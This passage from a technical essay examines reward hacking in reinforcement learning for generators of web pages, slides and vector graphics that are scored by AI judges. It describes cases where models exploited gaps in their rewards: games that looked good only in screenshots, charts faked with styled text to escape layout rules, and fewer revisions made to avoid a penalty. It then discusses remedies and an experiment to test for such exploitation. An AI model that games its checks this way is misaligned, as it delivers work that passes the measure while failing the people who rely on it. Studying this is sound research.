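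Another remedy is to omit the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Scores of 7.00 and 7.01 then give advantages of −0.005 and 0.005, so near-ties barely affect training. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) lists several studies of how the division interacts with imperfect rewards. *WebUIProof* uses an older method, PPO, and standardises advantages over a batch of 24 pages from different requests, so a single group of near-ties doesn't set its own scale.

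### Slower learning or none

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer theoretical support for the fourth premise in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that any evaluator reduces a complex goal to a simple score, so outputs of different quality receive the same reward. Optimisation then pushes the model towards the outputs that are easier to produce. A generator may receive the same reward for a page with touching letters as for a page with well-set text.

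Training does not favor uneven rows over even ones if both earn the same reward and are equally easy to write, so a generator's rate of uneven rows might rise, fall or stay the same. The survey also cites a stricter definition of reward hacking, under which pursuing the measured reward makes the true result worse. A generator that keeps its old flaws does not meet that definition, but the one that learns to add photographs and misplaced cards together might.

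The strongest objection is that training tolerates a surprising amount of error. Rad and colleagues modelled GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards and found that the outcome depends on J, the rate at which good solutions pass minus the rate at which bad ones do. If a page passes unless the judge flags it, J = (1 − f) − (1 − h) = h − f, the same quantity as in the reward gap. When J is positive, bad solutions die out, and errors affect only how quickly the model learns. When J is zero, nothing changes systematically, and when it is negative, bad solutions take over.

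They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while flipping some of the rewards at random. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that training on code tolerates high verifier error rates. When the verifier failed 5% of good answers and passed 5% of bad ones, the best average unit-test score during training was 0.892. With 40% errors of each kind (J = 0.2), it was 0.851. With 50%, where the reward carries no information, it was 0.781. Each result comes from a single random seed and shows the best point of a run, which makes unstable training look better than it is. Even so, a judge with h − f = 0.22 might be good enough by this standard.

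The first of three replies is that a slower rate can matter a great deal in a run of limited length. By Rad and colleagues' equation, if the reward depends on nothing else, training with a judge with h = 0.40 and f = 0.18 takes between five and six times as long as training with a perfect one to cut the share of flawed pages from 50% to 5%. Reaching 1% takes almost ten times as long.

A real reward varies for many other reasons, which makes a small signal harder to detect. If everything except the 0.036 deduction in *WebUIProof* gives the rewards a standard deviation of 0.15, then with a perfect judge it would take about 140 flawed and 140 sound pages for the difference in average reward to reach twice its standard error. With h − f = 0.22, it would take about 2,900 of each, because the number is proportional to 1 / (h − f)². The training run in *WebUIProof* had 100 steps of 24 pages, or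 2,400 pages, so under these assumptions it would end before the judge's small preference for even spacing could be distinguished from noise.

The second reply is that J has to be positive for each kind of flaw, not just on average. The experiments on code flipped rewards at random, so every kind of bad answer was equally likely to be rewarded. Suppose a judge has a J of 0.44 for broken words and 0 for touching letters. If the two flaws are equally common, the average is 0.22, but training would remove the broken words and leave the touching letters. Rad and colleagues warn that labels made by AI can contain systematic biases as well as random noise.

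Third, a judge's recall can fall during training even if the judge never changes. If half of a generator's flaws are broken words and half are touching letters, Argon's overall recall starts at about 52%. As training removes the broken words, the remaining flaws are mostly touching letters, and recall drops towards 17%. A developer who measured the judge only before training would overestimate its recall later on.

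These replies make a good case that unpenalized flaws persist. The case that training amplifies them is weaker, because it depends on the flaws accompanying something the judge rewards, and whether they do will vary with the generator and the rubric.

If a program can measure a flaw, developers can test whether the judge's weak signal is enough to reduce it. For uneven rows, they would train on the judge's score, read the bounding boxes of every generated page, and record the share of uneven rows without including it in the reward. The signal would be sufficient if the share fell, but not if it stayed flat. If the share rose, they could check which other page features had increased with it, then repeat the run with a penalty for the measured unevenness.

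## What generators learned to exploit in training

Two groups training models to write web pages in 2026 found that quality fell in areas the reward did not cover. One group's generator wrote games that worked better but looked worse, while the other's wrote games that looked good in a screenshot but did not work.

### Better games that looked worse

In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a method they call WebCatalyst to train the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to write browser games. The model made five attempts at each of 640 requests rewritten from Reddit posts.

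A judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, played each game for up to eight turns. After every turn, it compared the screenshots from before and after and scored the result. It then combined these assessments into a score from 0 to 100 without looking at the screenshots again. Reliable interaction and a good match with the request had weights of 0.20 each, visual stability and aesthetics 0.15 each, and clear feedback, a legible game state and game progress 0.10 each. The score therefore depended mostly on interaction, but also on appearance.

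The table gives scores out of 100. The last column is accuracy on WebGen-Bench, a separate test with ordinary web pages.

| Training | Aesthetics | Functionality | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 56.1 | 48.8 |
| Judge's score | 71.3 | 60.5 | 52.2 |
| Judge's score and penalty, model's own earlier pages as reference | 82.7 | 57.3 | 55.5 |
| Judge's score and penalty, GPT-5.5's pages as reference | 82.3 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
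| Same as above, with extra credit for code behind successful actions | 87.5 | 63.2 | 56.9 |

Training on the judge's score alone raised functionality by 4.4 points and lowered aesthetics by 10.2. The generator simplified the visual structure and left out features, while keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify. Accuracy on ordinary web pages rose in the same run, so measuring it did not reveal these problems.

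Wang and colleagues say the judge was insensitive to the visual loss, but training could have favoured plainer games even if the judge had registered the loss in full, because of how the score is weighted. The 10.2-point loss would have lowered the score by only 0.15 × 10.2, or about 1.5 points. The four parts of the score that depend most on function have a combined weight of 0.60, so a 4.4-point rise in each would have added about 2.6 points. This estimate is rough because a different evaluator produced the figures in the table. The judge's own aesthetics scores during the run would help settle the question, since they would have fallen if it registered the loss and stayed level if it didn't.

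### A penalty for looking worse than a reference

To stop the visual decline, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a reference page for every request before training. The judge played these pages too. For both the reference and the generator's attempt, software selected the screenshot with the highest visual score, to avoid comparing a finished scene with a start screen. A judge then compared the two screenshots and gave the attempt a penalty D, from 0 if it looked at least as good as the reference to 100 if it looked dramatically worse. The reward was

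r = (S − D) / 100

where S is the judge's score from playing the game. Suppose one attempt scores 80 but looks plainer than the reference, with D = 30, and another scores 74 with D = 0. Without the penalty, the first attempt wins by 6 points. With it, the second wins, 0.74 to 0.50.

A page earns no bonus in this comparison for looking better than the reference, so extra decoration cannot make up for broken controls. The penalty brought the aesthetics score back up to 82.3, slightly above its starting level, but also erased about half of the gain in functionality.

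Using the model's own earlier pages as references worked about as well at first as using GPT-5.5's pages, but several scores declined later in training. The gains lasted with GPT-5.5's pages. A likely reason is that a generator that has overtaken its old pages isn't penalized for losing that lead.

The judge is told to apply the penalty only when the difference between the two screenshots is obvious, and normally not when their visual scores are within 8 points of each other. This keeps some noise out of the reward, but it would also leave the 4 px error in the row of cards unpenalized.

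### No people scored the aesthetics

Cookie-Bench's automated evaluator produced the aesthetics and functionality scores for 156 requests for small games. It provisionally scores each game from its opening screen, has an agent play the game, then reviews the record of play and adjusts the scores. Wang and colleagues ran the evaluator with Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rather than the model that supplied the training reward, so the aesthetics scores are less likely to repeat that model's errors. They may still not reflect what people would notice.

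The evaluator gives a score of zero to games that fail to launch, but more launch failures would have lowered functionality scores as well. The fall in aesthetics scores therefore probably reflects how the working games looked.

Wang and colleagues list only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the scores vary between runs. In the last row of the table, giving more credit to the JavaScript behind successful actions raised aesthetics by 5.2 points, although that change does not target appearance. Perhaps the evaluator rates working games as better looking, or perhaps scores vary by several points between runs. The 10.2-point fall is larger, and the training curves also show aesthetics declining as functionality rose.

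People rated more than 70 pages for overall experience without knowing which model had made each one, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.81. Yet aesthetics fell by 10 points when that judge's score was the only reward. The rated pages came from models of very different ability, and telling a strong model's page from a weak one's is easier than ranking five attempts by the same model. High agreement on such a sample does not show that a judge is safe to train against.

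Training with a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-27B, gave worse results. Its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, and the aesthetics score ended at 75.4, below the starting level. That run appears to have included the penalty, so the penalty's effect probably depends on whether the judge can detect the difference.

### Better slide content, worse layout

*CogEvol* reports a similar trade-off in presentation slides and identifies a more specific cause. Its generators write each slide as a list of elements with numerical positions. The judge's score for content made up 60% of the reward, and the other 40% came from rules that measured collisions, table overflow, chart geometry and use of the canvas.

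A bug in the order of the coordinate conversions left the rules with too little signal to constrain the layout. At the worst point in the early rounds, the content score had risen by 0.46 on a five-point scale, while the layout score had fallen by 0.31. Layouts were severely broken on 45% of slides. After the team repaired the rules, content and layout improved together.

The repair probably worked because some attempts had both good content and a good layout, and the repaired rules finally ranked those attempts highest. Trading layout for content probably still raised the total score. If the rules had tracked the layout score exactly, the worse layout would have subtracted 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.12 points, while the better content would have added 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.28.

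Layout quality can also decline when a model isn't exploiting its reward. After the slide training, the team trained the 27-billion-parameter model on interactive web pages, and its slide layout score fell from 77.5 to 74.3. Slides earned no reward at that stage, so the model probably forgot some of what it had learned about them. These layout scores also came from a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than from human raters.

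### Games that worked only as screenshots

CogEvol's original reward for interactive pages used only still images. In one run with the 4-billion-parameter model, games made up a third of the training batch, more than any other type of page. The game score fell by 12.1 points, while scores rose for the other page types the team had emphasised. In an earlier run with few games, the game score had not changed. Extra training on games apparently taught the generator to make attractive opening screens, because the reward did not measure whether the games responded to input.

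The team then added a probe, a program that operates each page in a browser. It presses start buttons before trying the other controls and records what changes. Because many games are animated, the probe first waits and records which drawing commands run without any input. Only new commands after an input count as a response.

The probe's interactivity score had a weight of 0.3 out of 1.2 in the weighted average, so a completely unresponsive page that was otherwise perfect would still earn 1 − 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.75. The team therefore set the reward to zero if none of the controls the probe could operate had any effect, if a simulation's canvas stayed blank, or if a game's only usable control did nothing.

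Retraining the smaller model from the same checkpoint, with the same data and schedule, raised the game score by 5.8 points instead of lowering it by 12.1. The table shows the results for the 27-billion-parameter model, all scored with the new reward.

| Training on interactive pages | Games | Code exercises | Learning pages | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
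| Screenshot-only reward | 18.8 | 59.1 | 67.2 | 59.6 |
| Reward with probe and zero rule | 57.6 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 63.7 |

The screenshot-only reward lowered the game score by 36 points but the average over all types by less than one point, so the average would have hidden the problem. The old scoring also understated the drop in games, putting it at only 9.7 points.

The comparison between 18.8 and 57.6 favours the second model because it was trained on the same measure that produced these scores. Human tests also suggest an improvement, but only weakly. Testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable in a build trained with the old reward and 3 of 30 in a build trained with the new reward. The prompts differed between the two rounds, and chance could easily produce a gap of this size. All eight games in the second round were playable.

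The improvement did not appear on EE-Eval, an outside benchmark that compares the structure of interactive computer-science explanations with an expert-approved version. The model trained on screenshots scored slightly higher than the other model, 57.96 against 57.50, although 11 of its 127 pages produced browser errors, compared with 4 for the other model. EE-Eval does not focus on games, so this does not contradict the main result, but it shows that a general test can miss a failure confined to one type of page.

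The human evidence for the zero rule itself is better. Of 128 pages with human ratings, the rule gave 18 a zero. The rater scored 13 of those above zero, but the average rating for all 18 was only 0.32 out of 5.

The probe may also have loopholes. It could count a button that only changes colour as responsive, and it skips controls it cannot operate, such as those in some drag-and-drop games. *CogEvol* does not report a generator exploiting either loophole.

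After the change, testers still found faults that the reward did not penalise, such as pages that mixed languages and elements that sometimes overlapped. The share of pages with mixed languages fell from 6 of 24 to 4 of 30. This fits the view that training leaves unpenalised flaws in place, but not the claim that it makes them more common.

### Avoiding a rule instead of satisfying it

CogEvol's slide generator learned to get around the rules about charts by faking charts with styled text, which those rules did not cover. The team then added a penalty for fake charts. The rules went through five versions, each fixing something the generator had just learned to exploit.

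A penalty for uneven gaps could have a similar effect. A generator could avoid it by stacking everything in one column, which leaves no rows of cards to space unevenly. Developers would need to track how many rows the generator writes as well as how many are uneven.

In ReLook, an earlier case, a model revises its page after feedback from a judge. Li and colleagues at first penalised revisions that scored lower than the previous version. The model learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often, without improving its revisions.

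They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far, with up to ten new attempts per round. This raised the score on a 300-task benchmark from 25.84 to 27.88. But the rule requires no minimum improvement, so it can accept a revision that scored higher by chance. If ten revisions are no better than the current page and all eleven scores vary at random in the same way, the chance that at least one revision outscores the current page is 10/11, or 91%.

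### Closing loopholes in advance

ReLook gives zero reward when a page fails to render, so the judge cannot give credit for code that looks plausible but does not produce a page. Adding this rule raised the benchmark score from 24.89 to 25.84. The share of pages that rendered also rose, from about 40% early in training to about 80% at the end, helped by a prompt that told the model to write executable code. The benchmark also gives failed renders zero, so part of the gain probably came from more pages rendering rather than from better-looking pages.

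Very long code is a potential loophole when a model learns to reproduce pictures as SVG, a format that describes drawings in code. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, reward a close match between the rendered drawing and a target image. A match in pixels alone does nothing to discourage thousands of tiny shapes. PyAutoTrace, a conventional tracing program, matched the targets well but used almost 100,000 more tokens than the original code. The researchers therefore included a term for length in the reward:

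R = 1 − (max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀)²

where L is the length of the generated code and L₀ that of the original. The term is 1 if the code is no more than half the original's length, 0.75 if the lengths are equal, and 0 if the code is one and a half times as long. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's code was about 2,800 tokens longer than the originals on average. Afterwards, the excess was about 250 tokens, and the pixel error had fallen by half.

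### Different causes need different remedies

The failures that the researchers observed fall into three groups.

| Cause | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen visual loss | WebCatalyst's games became plainer | Penalty for looking worse than a reference |
| Unseen visual loss | CogEvol's slide layouts broke | Repaired geometry rules |
| Unmeasured behaviour | CogEvol's games did not respond | Probe and zero rule |
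| Gamed rule | CogEvol's generator faked charts | Penalty for fake charts |
| Gamed rule | ReLook's model revised less often | Accept only revisions with higher scores |

A judge that read images more accurately might have prevented the visual losses. It would not have prevented the failures in the games, because a still image cannot show whether a button works. It also would not have stopped ReLook's model from avoiding revisions, because the penalty made avoiding them more rewarding.

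The groups can overlap. If WebCatalyst's judge did detect that the games looked plainer, they became plainer because aesthetics had a low weight, not because the judge missed the change. The slide layouts broke because a measurement was faulty, so direct measurement also needs testing before it becomes part of a reward.

### No demonstration for flaws of a few pixels

None of these studies shows a generator exploiting flaws of only a few pixels. WebCatalyst's aesthetics score covers a game's whole appearance, and the visual losses Wang and colleagues describe are much larger than an uneven gap. *CogEvol* reports broken layouts but no counts of small offsets.

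CogEvol's generator writes each element's position as a number, so anyone with the slides from successive checkpoints could count near-misses in alignment without a judge or a browser.

When there is a target image, a pixel comparison detects a small shift, but the difference it measures is tiny. Moving a 200 px tall card sideways by 4 px changes two strips totaling 1,600 pixels, or 0.12% of a 1,440 × 900 px screenshot. Rodriguez and colleagues also compare edges, which gives outlines more weight, but they blur the edges first, so a slightly misplaced line can still earn partial credit.

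### An experiment that could show exploitation

Training a generator on the judge's score and measuring the gaps between elements in its layouts would show whether uneven rows become more common. To show that the generator exploits the judge, an experiment also has to establish that the judge's score causes the increase and that people consider the result worse.

1. Collect 1,340 requests for pages that need rows of similar elements, such as product cards or pricing plans. Use 640 for training, as WebCatalyst did, and keep 700 for testing. Let the generator choose its own CSS values, and check that it sometimes produces uneven rows before training.
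2. Measure the judge's recall on injected flaws, and write down before training which kinds it is expected to miss. Include one that it detects well, such as broken words, for comparison.
3. Train three versions of the generator from the same checkpoint. The first receives the judge's score. The second receives the same score minus a deduction for measured unevenness. The third receives the judge's scores shuffled among the attempts at each request, so that they carry no information about quality. Repeat each version with three random seeds.
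4. Every ten training steps, generate one page for each test request and read its bounding boxes. Record the number of rows, the share that are uneven and the size of each error.
5. Show people pages from the first and last checkpoints in random order, without saying which is which, and ask which page is better. For pages with an uneven row, also make a copy in which a program has corrected the gaps and nothing else. Ask people to choose between the two.

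The trained generator's pages will differ from the earlier ones in many ways. People might prefer the later pages for their photographs and still dislike their spacing. A corrected copy differs from its original only in the gap, so having people choose between the two isolates the gap's effect.

The results would distinguish several explanations:

| Uneven rows with judge's score | Uneven rows with shuffled scores | Do people prefer the corrected copy? | Likely explanation |
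|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | No change | Yes | The generator exploits a blind spot |
| Increase | No change | No | The flaw spreads, but people do not mind |
| Increase | Similar increase | Yes or no | Training causes drift unrelated to the judge's preferences |
| No change | No change | Yes | The flaw persists without exploitation |
| Decrease | No change | Yes or no | The judge's weak signal is enough to reduce the flaw |

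The version with the measured deduction tests whether the problem can be fixed. The deduction works if uneven rows become rarer and people like that version's pages at least as much. If the total number of rows also drops sharply, the generator may be avoiding rows, as CogEvol's generator avoided charts.

With 700 independent pages at each checkpoint, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of pages with an uneven row. About 195 pairs would give the same chance of detecting a 60% preference for the corrected copy. The three random seeds are still necessary because even a large sample of pages from one run does not measure how much runs differ.

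WebCatalyst's judge cost about $1,075 for 40 training steps, so nine similar runs would cost roughly $9,700 in judge fees, plus the generator's computing time. A judge that looks at one screenshot instead of playing a game for eight turns should cost much less.

The test software also needs checking before anyone compares checkpoints. CogEvol found that its test software had been sending models a template instead of the requested topic, which made a gain of 4.8 points look like 11.6.
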